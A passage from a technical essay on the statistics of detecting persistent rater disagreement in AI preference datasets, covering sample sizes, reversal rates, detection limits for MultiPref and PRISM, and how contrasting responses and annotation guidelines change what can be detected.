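The power of a pooled test also depends on how consistency is distributed among raters. Suppose a tenth of raters always repeat their answer, and everyone else picks A or B at random with equal probability. On every comparison, half of the consistent raters choose A and half choose B. The average ρ is still 0.1, but a sample of 62 raters might contain two consistent raters or eleven, so power falls from 80% to about 73%. With six raters who each repeat 100 comparisons, there would be a 53% chance of recruiting no consistent raters.

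A positive result from the pooled test shows that some comparisons divide people persistently, but not which ones. Averaging can also hide a single very divisive comparison among many on which raters don't differ. Testing each comparison separately avoids this but introduces a multiple-testing problem. If raters don't differ on any of the comparisons, ten tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive.

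The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used it when testing whether raters' reading behaviour predicted their agreement. With 62 evenly split pairs on each of ten comparisons, a separate test would then require 42 matches instead of 38. The best method depends on where the disagreement lies:

| Persistent differences | Power of the pooled test | Chance that separate tests find any |
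|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1 on all ten comparisons | 80% | 26% |
| ρ = 0.5 on one, zero on the other nine | 34% | 93% |

A developer who doesn't know which case is more likely can run both kinds of test, giving half of the 5% significance level to the pooled test and dividing the other half among the ten separate ones. Power is then at least 70% in the first row and 88% in the second, so running both seems worthwhile.

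Separate tests become expensive when a developer wants to classify a whole dataset. These are the requirements for finding any given comparison with ρ = 0.16 at 80% power:

| Comparisons tested | False-positive rate per test | Pairs per comparison | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 241 | 241 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 456 | 4,560 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 667 | 66,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 875 | 875,000 |

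With 1,000 comparisons, the correction multiplies the pairs needed per comparison by 3.6, but most of the growth comes from needing new pairs for every comparison, which multiplies the total by 1,000. A developer could instead accept a fixed share of false alarms among the flagged comparisons, but each comparison would still need hundreds of pairs. Most teams would do better to pool comparisons first and separately test only a few chosen in advance.

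### A guarantee that asks for 100 times as many pairs

Saravanan and colleagues give a much larger sample size. Their procedure classifies each comparison by whether τ is above or below a threshold. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold, *Q* the number of comparisons and *e* the permitted chance of any error. They guarantee correct classification if each comparison has at least

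(32/Γ²) × log(6Q/e) repeated pairs and (128/Γ²) × log(6Q/e) single labels

There is a similar but smaller requirement for labels that allow "no preference".

To distinguish τ = 0.16 from zero, a developer would put the threshold halfway between them, so Γ is 0.08. For one comparison and a 5% chance of error, the guarantee requires about 24,000 pairs and 96,000 single labels. The matching test needs 241 pairs and gets its baseline from the same labels.

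Nearly all of the gap comes from how accurately the proof requires the average product to be estimated. The threshold is at 0.08, only half the effect away. The proof requires the estimate of τ to be within half that distance, 0.04, and allows the repeated pairs only half of that error. The average product must therefore be estimated to within 0.02, an eighth of the effect, which multiplies the sample size by 64. The remaining factor of about 1.5 comes from requiring a lower chance of error and from using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any average of independent values within a fixed range.

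Some of this caution is useful, because the guarantee controls missed differences as strictly as false alarms and covers many comparisons at once. Going from one comparison to 1,000 multiplies the pairs needed per comparison by only 2.4. But the proof is stricter than necessary, because an estimate can be off by almost Γ and still fall on the correct side of the threshold. Allowing that larger error would cut the number of pairs required to a quarter.

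The guarantee is called distribution-free because it requires no assumption about how preferences vary between raters. The matching test requires almost no such assumption either. Each pair of labels either matches or doesn't, so when raters don't differ, the number of matches on an evenly split comparison is exactly binomial. Both methods still assume that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater.

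In their own simulation, far fewer pairs were enough than the guarantee requires. The true values were at least 0.13 from the thresholds. At that distance, the formula requires about 9,000 pairs even for a single comparison. They tried between 2 and 64 pairs per comparison, with 512 single labels, and could classify the comparisons reliably within that range. A developer can treat the guarantee as proof that enough data will settle the question, but the binomial calculation is a better way to decide how many pairs to collect.

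### How often people reverse themselves

To choose a sample size, a developer has to guess ρ. Published reversal rates help if the study also shows how often different people disagree:

ρ = 1 − (rate at which a rater's two answers differ) / (rate at which two raters differ)

If raters contradict themselves 20% of the time and each other 40% of the time, ρ is 0.5.

The best data come from moral judgements about kidney transplants. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger study analysed 52 participants, who saw six of the comparisons twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

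On the three controversial comparisons, participants gave their own more frequent answer 86% to 88% of the time on average. Someone who chooses one patient with probability 0.86 gives two different answers 24% of the time, not 14%. But participants ranged from complete consistency to an even split, which lowers the average rate of differing answers. Based on the published means and standard deviations, two answers from one participant differed about 17% to 20% of the time, while answers from two participants differed 40% to 50% of the time. After allowing for the limited number of repeats, the correlation ρ is about 0.5 to 0.6. Around 20 raters, each answering twice, would be enough to detect a correlation that large.

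In the three uncontroversial comparisons, by contrast, more than 99% of answers favored the same patient, and participants disagreed with themselves about as often as with each other, roughly 1% of the time. The implied ρ is close to zero, so the few dissenting answers look like slips rather than minority views.

Participants reversed their answers to the controversial comparisons more often when their other choices suggested that they had little preference between the two patients. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, which makes simple haste an unlikely explanation. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study of sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer. Those rates would give ρ between 0.6 and 0.84 if people had split evenly between the two answers.

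Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They report average instability of 6% to 20%, which was higher for comparisons with more trade-offs. Instability is again the share of answers that depart from a person's usual choice, and with few repeats it understates how much people waver. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would depart from their "usual" answer only 34% of the time on average, because whichever side came up more often counts as usual. For the least stable comparison, two answers from one person could differ up to about 38% of the time. If people split evenly on that comparison, ρ would be at least 0.23.

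Comparisons of AI responses are harder to assess. The 32% reversal rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies that ρ is at most 0.36, but the study's data can't tighten that bound because each person judged answers to their own questions. By the same calculation, the upper bound is 0.48 for choices originally rated "much better" and 0.17 for those rated "slightly better". The interface also allowed "about the same", so some of these changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other response.

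*Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) reports 90.5% self-consistency among raters who compared sets of cause-and-effect relations extracted from text. Its agreement figures are consistent with there being seven raters and imply that two raters typically disagreed about 21% of the time. Together, the self-consistency and disagreement rates give a ρ of about 0.55. But 19 matches out of 21 is also 90.5%, and if there were only 21 repeats, the true reversal rate could be from 1% to 30% and ρ could be zero. The raters also followed detailed rules about which relations to prefer, so their choices reveal little about taste.

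Other reports of inconsistency can't be converted. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, matched prompts by text similarity, so some of the changes they found may reflect real differences between the prompts.

| Judgement | One person's answers differ | Two people's answers differ | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation, controversial | 17–20% | 40–50% | 0.5–0.6 |
| Kidney allocation, uncontroversial | About 1% | About 1% | About 0 |
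| Kidney allocation, least stable in the larger study | Up to 38% | Unknown | At least 0.23 if evenly split |
| AI responses to people's own questions | 32% | Unknown | At most 0.36 |
| Extracted causal relations | 9.5% | About 21% | 0.55, very uncertain |

The kidney results are a poor basis for planning a study of chatbot preferences, because the researchers chose those comparisons to divide people. If raters reverse themselves on 32% of AI comparisons, a study needs about 48 pairs when different raters disagree 50% of the time, 155 when they disagree 40% of the time and 840 when they disagree 35% of the time. Until someone measures both rates on the same comparisons, planning for ρ = 0.1, or about 620 pooled pairs, is a reasonable precaution.

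## How many raters and comparisons per rater detection needs

When raters label different comparisons instead of repeating the same one, the amount of data needed to detect types depends mainly on whether the analyst knows which response each type would favor. With two equally common types and δ = 0.2, one type picks the more traditional response 60% of the time and the other 40%. If the analyst knows which response is more traditional, the analyst can check whether a rater picks the more traditional response in both of two comparisons or in neither. This happens 52% of the time, compared with 50% if raters choose at random. If the analyst doesn't know, the simplest clue is whether two raters agree on both comparisons or disagree on both, which happens 50.08% of the time.

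### Known direction

Code each choice as +1 if the rater picked the more traditional response and −1 otherwise, then add up each rater's labels. If raters toss coins on 20 comparisons, their totals average zero and have a variance of 20. With the two types, half the totals center on +4 and half on −4, which raises the variance to about 35. For *n* comparisons the variance is

n + n(n − 1)δ²

The first term is the coin-tossing variance, and the second is zero unless raters differ. The number of raters needed for 80% power then follows from the same steps as for repeats, with *n* in place of *m* and δ² in place of ρ:

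R ≈ 12.4 / [n(n − 1)δ⁴]

This formula and the other sample sizes and detection limits given here without a source are approximations, not published results. The second column below shows the formula's results for δ = 0.2. The third column allows for the extra variation in totals when types exist, which the formula leaves out.

| Comparisons per rater | Raters, by the formula | Raters, with the extra variation | Total labels |
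|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,870 | 3,870 | 7,740 |
| 5 | 387 | 425 | 2,130 |
| 10 | 86 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 32 | 640 |

Collecting more labels from each rater improves detection more than adding raters, because the evidence comes from pairs of labels by the same person. Doubling the number of raters doubles the number of pairs, but doubling the labels from each rater roughly quadruples it. With 4,000 labels in total, 2,000 raters who label two comparisons each can reveal a δ as small as 0.24, while 200 raters who label 20 each can reveal one as small as 0.11.

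*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites a public Chatbot Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each. If the votes were spread evenly across users and each compared a more traditional response with a less traditional one, an analyst with voter identifiers could detect a δ of about 0.07. The analyst could detect the same δ in PRISM, also public, with about a ninth as many labels, because its raters made 19 comparisons each.

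This has a limit, because a handful of raters may all belong to one type, and a small minority is easy to miss.

The advice is different for training a reward model. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is smallest when each label comes from a newly drawn rater. More labels from the same people average out those people's noise but don't make them more representative of the population. One label per rater is the worst possible design for detection, however, because detection relies on comparing each person with themselves. Barreto and colleagues also allow the same person to be drawn more than once, and they require a rater identifier on every label.

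As with repeats, the analyst has to subtract the average label when the labels don't split evenly. Here the overall average is enough if raters receive comparisons at random. An unusually good traditional response then adds noise to a rater's total but doesn't make that rater's labels agree with each other, so the test can work even when only one rater sees each comparison.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the same kind of score in a survey of 15,000 people in five countries. They showed each person 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60. For each prompt, they had selected responses at two poles of a value dimension, such as traditional and secular, plus a balanced one. They scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. They found that these averages varied widely within every country.

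Some of that spread would appear even if everyone were alike. About 70% of the prompts covered two dimensions, so a participant made roughly seven choices on each if the prompts were evenly divided. People who picked at random among the three responses would have averages with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The analysis should test whether the actual spread exceeds what chance would produce. In each country, 3,000 people with seven choices each would be enough to detect a δ of about 0.1.

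### Unknown direction

Often nobody knows in advance what divides the raters, which could be politics, tone, or something that has no name. The analyst then has no consistent way to code a rater's labels before adding them up.

Overlap can make up for this. Whichever response each type favors, two raters of the same type agree on each comparison slightly more than half the time, and two raters of different types agree slightly less than half the time. So if Ana and Ben agreed on one comparison, they are a little more likely to agree on the next. Their four labels on these two comparisons form a loop from Ana to Ben through the first comparison and back through the second. The product of the four labels averages δ⁴, or 0.0016 when δ is 0.2.

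In a large dataset, few pairs of raters share two comparisons, but longer loops also carry evidence. Ana may share a comparison with Ben, Ben another with Carla, and Carla a third with Ana. Each additional rater in the loop multiplies the average product by δ². It also multiplies the number of loops by about (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1), since a rater has *n* − 1 other comparisons and each of these has *k* − 1 other raters. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of loops, so the squared strength of the evidence changes by a factor of (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1)δ⁴ with each step. If that factor is below 1, longer loops add less and less. If it is above 1, they add more and more. The threshold is therefore

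(n − 1)(k − 1)δ⁴ > 1

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, found this threshold for crowdsourcing, where workers of varying reliability answer yes-or-no questions and the analyst knows neither the correct answers nor which workers to trust. Their algorithm estimates the answers, scores each worker against those estimates, gives more weight to the workers who score well, and repeats. In a preference dataset, the "correct answer" corresponds to the response that the first type favors, and workers who are usually wrong correspond to the second type. They measure the crowd's quality by *q*, the average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is a worker's chance of being right. For two equal and opposed types, *q* is δ², so their condition *q*²(*n* − 1)(*k* − 1) > 1 becomes the one above.

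These are the fewest comparisons per rater that exceed the threshold:

| Raters per comparison | δ = 0.2 (60% and 40%) | δ = 0.3 (65% and 35%) | δ = 0.4 (70% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never enough | Never enough | Never enough |
| 2 | 627 | 125 | 41 |
| 4 | 210 | 43 | 15 |
| 10 | 71 | 15 | 6 |

One rater per comparison is never enough because the labels don't reveal which response the first type of rater favors. If that type is equally likely to favor response A or B on each comparison, the labels look like independent coin tosses, even with rater identifiers.

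The condition doesn't depend on the total number of raters, because each new batch of raters brings new comparisons, each with its own unknown direction. At half the threshold, a test that combines loops of every length has only about 9% power, no matter how large the dataset is. A developer below the threshold needs more labels from each rater or more raters on each comparison.

The theorem behind the threshold rests on several assumptions:

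- A program assigns comparisons at random, with the same number for every rater and the same number of raters for every comparison.
- The dataset is so large that short loops are rare.
- Every comparison divides the types equally strongly.
- Raters have no general tendency to answer +1 or −1.
- Workers are right more often than not on average.

Two equal and opposed types violate the last assumption, because their average reliability is exactly 50%. Karger and colleagues explain that they need the assumption because reversing every correct answer and every worker's reliability would leave the data looking the same, so the algorithm couldn't tell which of the two solutions is right. This ambiguity doesn't matter for detection, since it makes no difference which type the analyst calls the first, but the theorem doesn't formally cover this case.

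The theorem also guarantees only that the algorithm works above the threshold. The evidence that it fails below the threshold comes from simulations, in which neither the algorithm nor an established alternative did better than a majority vote, which is no better than guessing when there are two equal types.

Real data may need more workers per question than the theory predicts. In one of their simulations, the predicted threshold was 4.3 workers per question, and the algorithm began to beat majority voting at five. They then had 28 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge which of two colors was closer to a third, for 50 sets of colors. The predicted threshold was about five workers per question, but the algorithm began to beat majority voting only at around eight, where (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1)*q*² was nearly 3. This was one small experiment, but it suggests aiming for a product of about 3, three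 times its threshold value, which raises the smallest detectable δ by about 30%.

The method is also harder to apply to preferences because Karger and colleagues designed it for questions with right answers. Many comparisons do have a better response that most people prefer, so the algorithm could mainly measure how reliably each rater picks that response rather than detect opposed tastes. The analyst has to adjust for each comparison's average label first, and four raters give only a rough estimate of that average.

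### What MultiPref and PRISM can detect

MultiPref has 227 raters, about 184 comparisons per rater and four raters on each comparison. PRISM has one rater per comparison. Of the 1,500 people who took part, 1,396 went on to have conversations, according to Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. These are the smallest type effects that each dataset could detect under ideal conditions:

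| Dataset | Known direction, all comparisons differ in it | Known direction, a fifth differ in it | Unknown direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| PRISM | 0.07 | 0.16 | None |

Not knowing the direction makes MultiPref about six times less sensitive. A δ of 0.04 means that the two types choose a given response 52% and 48% of the time, while 0.21 means about 60% and 40%. The 0.21 figure is a rough guide because MultiPref's raters overlap too much to meet the theorem's second assumption. The shortest loops, with two raters and two comparisons, would be enough on their own to detect a δ of 0.31. The true limit is probably between 0.21 and 0.31.

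The middle column matters because most pairs of responses don't differ along any given direction. If only a fifth do, just one in 25 pairs of comparisons has such a difference in both comparisons, which raises the smallest detectable δ by a factor of √5. A fifth is realistic for values. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from the same model, at least one response was traditional in 15% of the sets, and at least one emphasised economic and physical security in 30%. A similar problem arises when the direction is unknown. If the types disagree on only half of MultiPref's comparisons, its limit rises from 0.21 to 0.29.

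Community Alignment does worse than MultiPref when the direction is unknown, even though it has ten raters per shared prompt. If its overlapping labels were spread evenly across raters, each would have only about seven, and the limit would be roughly 0.37.

PRISM's figures depend on two conditions that the dataset doesn't meet. The first is that a rater's labels are related only through the rater's taste. PRISM's raters had an average of 5.7 conversations with 3.4 turns each, so about one in six pairs of labels by the same person comes from a single conversation. If labels within a conversation had a correlation of 0.1 because they share a topic, the average product over all pairs would be about 0.016, the same as for two types with δ = 0.13. The test would then almost certainly give a positive result even if all raters had identical tastes.

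This is easy to fix by using only pairs of labels from different conversations. Doing so drops a sixth of the pairs but raises PRISM's limit only from 0.071 to 0.075. Using only the first turn of each conversation would raise it to 0.13. But the gain from keeping later turns may be smaller than this difference, because Kirk and colleagues found that later-turn responses were more alike in style and content than first-turn responses, and that raters gave them closer scores.

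The second condition, that raters see the same mix of comparisons, fails because PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that raters' identities partly predicted which topics they chose. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Very small topic effects are enough to cause a false positive. If two halves of the raters wrote about topics that shifted anyone's choices by 3.5 percentage points in opposite directions, they would look like two types with δ = 0.07.

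An analyst could compare each choice with the average for its topic, but 30% of the prompts didn't fit any topic, and questions within a topic vary. A positive result close to PRISM's limit would therefore be weak evidence about taste. Kirk and colleagues warn that giving participants so much freedom complicates controlled experiments and limits statistical power.

Unequal workloads can also make these limits misleading. Suppose 100 raters give 2,000 labels. With 20 labels each, the test could detect a δ as small as 0.13. If ten of them gave 155 labels each and the other 90 gave five, there would be six times as many pairs, and the formula would give a limit of 0.085. But over 99% of the pairs would come from the ten busiest raters, so the test would mostly show whether those ten differ. Weighting all raters equally solves that problem but raises the limit to 0.27, because five labels provide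 so little information about a rater. HH-RLHF could present the same choice even if Anthropic released the rater identifiers, because its labels may come mostly from a few very active raters.

### Response features

In most real cases, the direction is only partly known. An analyst may not know what divides raters but can measure features of the responses, such as length, formality or how often they express uncertainty. Each feature supplies a possible direction for every comparison. Raters then do not need to judge the same comparisons, because the feature connects comparisons that have no raters in common.

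The number of raters needed grows slowly with the number of features tested. With the Bonferroni correction, testing ten features takes about 1.9 times as many raters as testing one, and testing 1,000 takes about 3.6 times as many. Because the number of raters needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of δ, testing 1,000 features with the same raters raises the smallest detectable δ by only 38%. For MultiPref, it rises from 0.04 to 0.05, still far below the 0.21 for an unknown direction.

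Detection takes many more raters when a feature only partly matches the real disagreement. If the feature correctly predicts which response the first type favors in 75% of comparisons, the type effect along it is half as large, and detecting it takes 16 times as many raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used GPT-4o as an automatic judge of which of two responses better reflected a given value, and it was right 80% to 91% of the time on responses that people had selected to differ. Even those error rates would multiply the number of raters needed by between 2 and 8.

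The features can also come from the preference data. Barreto and colleagues treat each person's score for a response as a weighted sum of features that everyone shares. They learn the features from many raters, then keep them fixed and estimate only the weights for a new person, which takes a few examples. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several other recent methods that combine shared factors with personal weights. An analyst who uses learned features to test for types should learn them from one group of raters and run the test on another. Otherwise the features may fit chance patterns in the labels being tested, and the test may find differences that don't exist.

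Under the Bradley–Terry formula, ordinary logistic regression can determine a rater's weights from enough varied binary choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026), which also uses shared features and personal weights, concludes that a model can't adapt correctly to some new raters from binary choices alone, even with unlimited examples. But its proof concerns a simple one-layer transformer that has to convert a summary of the rater's choices into weights with a single fixed linear rule, a restriction that logistic regression doesn't have. The paper's remedy, recording how long raters take to answer, may still be useful when labels are scarce.

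### Learning each rater's preferences

Sorting raters into types takes more labels per person than detecting that types exist. With δ = 0.2 and a known direction, five labels from each of about 425 raters are enough for detection, but assigning 95% of raters to the correct type takes about 65 labels per rater.

When the direction is unknown, the analyst has to sort the raters and learn each type's preferences at the same time. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) analyzes this problem for equally large types that each follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own scores. Every rater compares random pairs from the same list of items. For each rater, the algorithm calculates each item's net wins, which are the number of times it won minus the number of times it lost. These net wins are much less noisy than the separate choices, because a list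 of 100 items has 4,950 possible pairs but only 100 net-win counts. The algorithm then groups raters with similar counts and fits one set of scores to each group.

When there are about as many items as raters, the number of comparisons each rater must make grows with the square of the number of types, times logarithmic factors. Going from two types to four therefore roughly quadruples the number. The formula is useful for estimating how the requirement scales, but not for planning a study. With two types, 1,000 raters and 1,000 items, the theorem requires about 337,000 comparisons per rater, and up to 14% of raters could still be placed in the wrong group. Much of that number comes from a conservative constant in the proof, and real requirements could be far smaller.

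Wu and colleagues also make assumptions that favor detection. They draw each type's scores independently at random, so the types differ on nearly everything. Rater types in a preference dataset probably agree about most responses and differ on a few, which would make them harder to separate.

Predicting individual preferences doesn't necessarily require distinct types. In *Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), each rater instead has personal weights on *r* shared factors, much as in Barreto and colleagues' model. With *d*₁ raters and *d*₂ items, they prove that accurate predictions require at least about

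r(1 + d₂/d₁)

comparisons per rater, and that this number multiplied by the square of a logarithm is enough. Both results leave out constant factors. With two factors, 1,000 raters and 1,000 items, the lower figure is 4 and the upper one is about 230. A developer who learned each rater's preferences separately would need about 14,000 by the same reckoning. Sharing factors between raters therefore saves a great deal, as long as raters judge the same items.

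Preference datasets usually lack that shared list of items. In a movie recommender, thousands of people may rate the same film, but a chatbot's response typically appears in only one comparison. A dataset with *R* raters then has 2*Rn*/*k* different responses, so *d*₂/*d*₁ is 2*n*/*k*. The requirement becomes *n* ≥ *r*(1 + 2*n*/*k*), which no number of comparisons per rater can satisfy unless *k* is more than 2*r*. The exact cutoff is uncertain because of the missing constants. The cutoff arises because each new comparison adds two responses with unknown scores, so with few raters per comparison, the unknowns grow as fast as the data. Learning from such a dataset depends on using measured features or a language model to relate new responses to old ones.

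Without any such relation, different comparisons can't replace repeats. Aiyer and Shao study how to rank models by their average benefit to users without assuming how a person's preferences on one task relate to those on another. They prove that some users must then compare the same two models on the same task several times. Estimating each user's preference and averaging the results takes a number of repeats that grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit between two models. Their better methods need only a multiple of log(1/Δ) repeats, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate.

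One of their methods estimates a user's preference from *W* wins and *L* losses as (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L). If a user picks the first model 90% of the time, the true Bradley–Terry gap is 2.20, but the estimate averages 1.20 with two repeats, 1.72 with five and 2.01 with ten. Adding users reduces the random error in the average but not this bias. Another of their methods randomly varies the number of repeats, so that most users answer only a few times and a small number answer often.

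## How responses, instructions and recruitment change what can be detected

The type effect δ depends on the raters, the responses they compare and the instructions they follow. The developer chooses the responses and instructions, and these choices can matter more than the size of the dataset because the number of raters a test needs is inversely proportional to the fourth power of δ. With two comparisons per rater and a known direction, doubling δ from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts that number sixteenfold, from 3,870 to about 240.

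### Contrasting responses

Suppose one type of rater scores the more traditional of two responses 0.4 points higher, and the other type scores it 0.4 points lower. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two types choose it 60% and 40% of the time, so δ is 0.20. If the developer finds two responses that differ twice as much, the gaps become 0.8 points, the shares become 69% and 31%, and δ rises to 0.38. The test then needs about one-fourteenth as many raters. The reduction is slightly less than sixteenfold because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens at large gaps.

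The two responses in a pair should differ on what raters disagree about but be similar in quality. If everyone in the first example also scored the traditional response 2 points higher because it was better written, the two types of rater would choose it 92% and 83% of the time, and detecting them would take nearly six times as many repeated pairs.

Language models rarely produce such contrasts by default. For the study behind Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on two value dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as for a wedding toast or productivity tips. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, and GPT-4o placed the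 answers on both dimensions. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression sides.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that these answers matched only 41% of human preferences, counting a person as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants could also pick a default answer from Llama-3.3-70B, but the main analysis left out those choices because they would have given one side of the scale an extra option. Americans picked the default 61% of the time, leaving about three usable choices per person on each dimension. If the lowest model scores were at the midpoints of the two scales, people who picked at random among the other three responses would match about 40% of the time.

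The evidence on sampled responses doesn't depend on that figure. When four responses were sampled independently, only 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% included a survival-values one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, didn't reliably increase these shares. They rose to 60% and 53% when the researchers asked a single model to write all four responses together and make them "represent diverse values", without naming either dimension. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a second of the same kind less likely.

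Out of 20 ordinary sets, a rater sees about three that include a traditional option, compared with 12 if a model wrote the options in each set together. For two types with δ = 0.2 and a known direction, that would cut the number of raters needed for detection from about 1,300 to about 80. This estimate counts each set as one comparison and assumes that the analyst can tell which sets contain the contrast.

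Zhang, Milli and colleagues also tested how the candidates affect training. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three versions of the data: four independent responses from Llama-3.3-70B, the original PRISM responses from 21 models, and four responses that Llama-3.3-70B wrote together. GPT-4o then picked the response in each set that best expressed a given value. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices by four methods, and the same judge compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that training changed nothing. These are the results for the smaller model with direct preference optimization:

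| Value the judge favored | Independent responses, one model | Original responses, 21 models | Responses written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

One model writing four responses together thus did better than 21 models responding independently, though not in every case. When the researchers put ten example choices in the prompt instead of training the smaller model, its survival-values win rate stayed close to 50% with the original PRISM responses (49%) but moved away from those values, to 43%, with the responses written together.

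An AI judge supplied all the training labels, so the experiment contains no human disagreement. Every label in a given run favored the same value, apart from ties and the judge's mistakes. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge was right 86% of the time on the traditional–secular dimension and 78% on the other. The lack of disagreement makes the negative result stronger, since training on independent responses often failed even when the simulated raters all favored the same value. The positive result is narrower because Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested only two dimensions. They acknowledge this and say they would ideally have shown that the method helps with many others.

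Contrasting responses also exaggerate how much raters disagree in ordinary use. If persistent disagreement is 0.04 on sets with a traditional option and zero on the rest, it averages 0.024 when 60% of sets include that option and 0.006 when 15% do. A developer also needs a random sample of ordinary comparisons to learn how often the disagreement matters to users.

Vague prompts also increase disagreement, but in a less useful way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced about a fifth of the disagreements they read to prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described the server's virtues and the other displayed a command line. A rater who reads such a prompt the same way each time adds to τ, even if all raters would agree once they knew what the user meant.

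### Detailed instructions

Detailed instructions can make raters agree. For *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups and had them all judge whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. The last column of the results below is twice the disagreement rate.

| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa | Largest possible average τ |
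|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 0.13 |

The short definition did no better than asking for personal feelings, so it was the detail that produced agreement.

The guidelines may have made raters more consistent with themselves or overridden their stable opinions. We can't tell which from the agreement rates, because Röttger and colleagues didn't have raters label the same comment twice. Raters who answered from personal feeling disagreed with each other 26% of the time. If they would have contradicted themselves 24% of the time on a second labeling, τ was 0.04 and the guidelines mostly removed noise. If that rate would have been only 6%, τ was 0.40 and the guidelines suppressed real differences. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which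 young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate comments as toxic, and non-Black raters were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Inconsistency alone wouldn't produce these patterns, so at least some of the disagreement on tasks like this one is probably stable.

When guidelines override raters' opinions, they arguably remove hidden context. If every rater applies the same rules perfectly, the labels no longer depend on who gave them, and a test that finds no difference between raters is correct. A company wants this when it trains a model to enforce a content policy. Röttger and colleagues recommend deciding in advance whether a dataset should record different beliefs or apply a single one.

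But the rules are hidden context if the reward model never receives them. They affect every label in the same way, so comparing raters cannot reveal them. Ghafouri and colleagues use notation in which a response depends on the rater, the item and a measurement condition that includes the wording of the instructions. Current practice records each response under only one condition. A developer who then treats the labels as users' preferences hides the differences between users, even though the labels are consistent.

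Guidelines also leave gaps, which raters fill with their own judgment. Suppose guidelines settle 90% of comparisons and the intraclass correlation on the rest is 0.16. Hidden context still affects the labels on the unsettled comparisons, but the average correlation across all comparisons is only 0.016. A pooled test therefore needs 100 times as many repeated pairs as it would if all the comparisons were like the unsettled ones.

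Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, argue that strict rubrics have made public preference datasets uniform, because labels collected under a rubric reflect its criteria instead of people's own preferences. They point to Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between AI-generated images, where users agreed on 94.4% of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one user labelled. The validation and test sets had no disagreements among 2,714 such pairs. At the training set's rate there would have been about 150, so filtering or some other difference in processing probably explains their absence better than a rubric does.

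Chen and colleagues' modelling results are also suggestive but inconclusive. Their method gives each rater a mixture of a few shared preference profiles. When they added color filters to images to create two artificial groups with opposite tastes, it predicted choices with 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single set of preferences. On OpenAI's summarisation data, going from one profile to five raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%. That fits the rubric explanation, and they note that the project kept only raters who agreed well enough with the researchers. But a perfect model would also gain just 0.4 points if there were two equally common types of rater who split 70–30 in opposite directions on one comparison in 50 and agreed on the others.

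An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning raters to detailed or open instructions and collecting repeats under both. If τ is high under open instructions and near zero under detailed ones, the detailed instructions override stable preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) has a suitable design for isolating the effect of wording, because its three groups received the same training and differed only in the question they answered about each comparison.

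Developers who need guidelines can still record how raters use them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that raters normally don't note which guideline they relied on, and proposes recording it for every item. Labels for which a rater can't cite a guideline would show where personal judgment remains. The Community Alignment team instead told raters to use their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

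### Small groups

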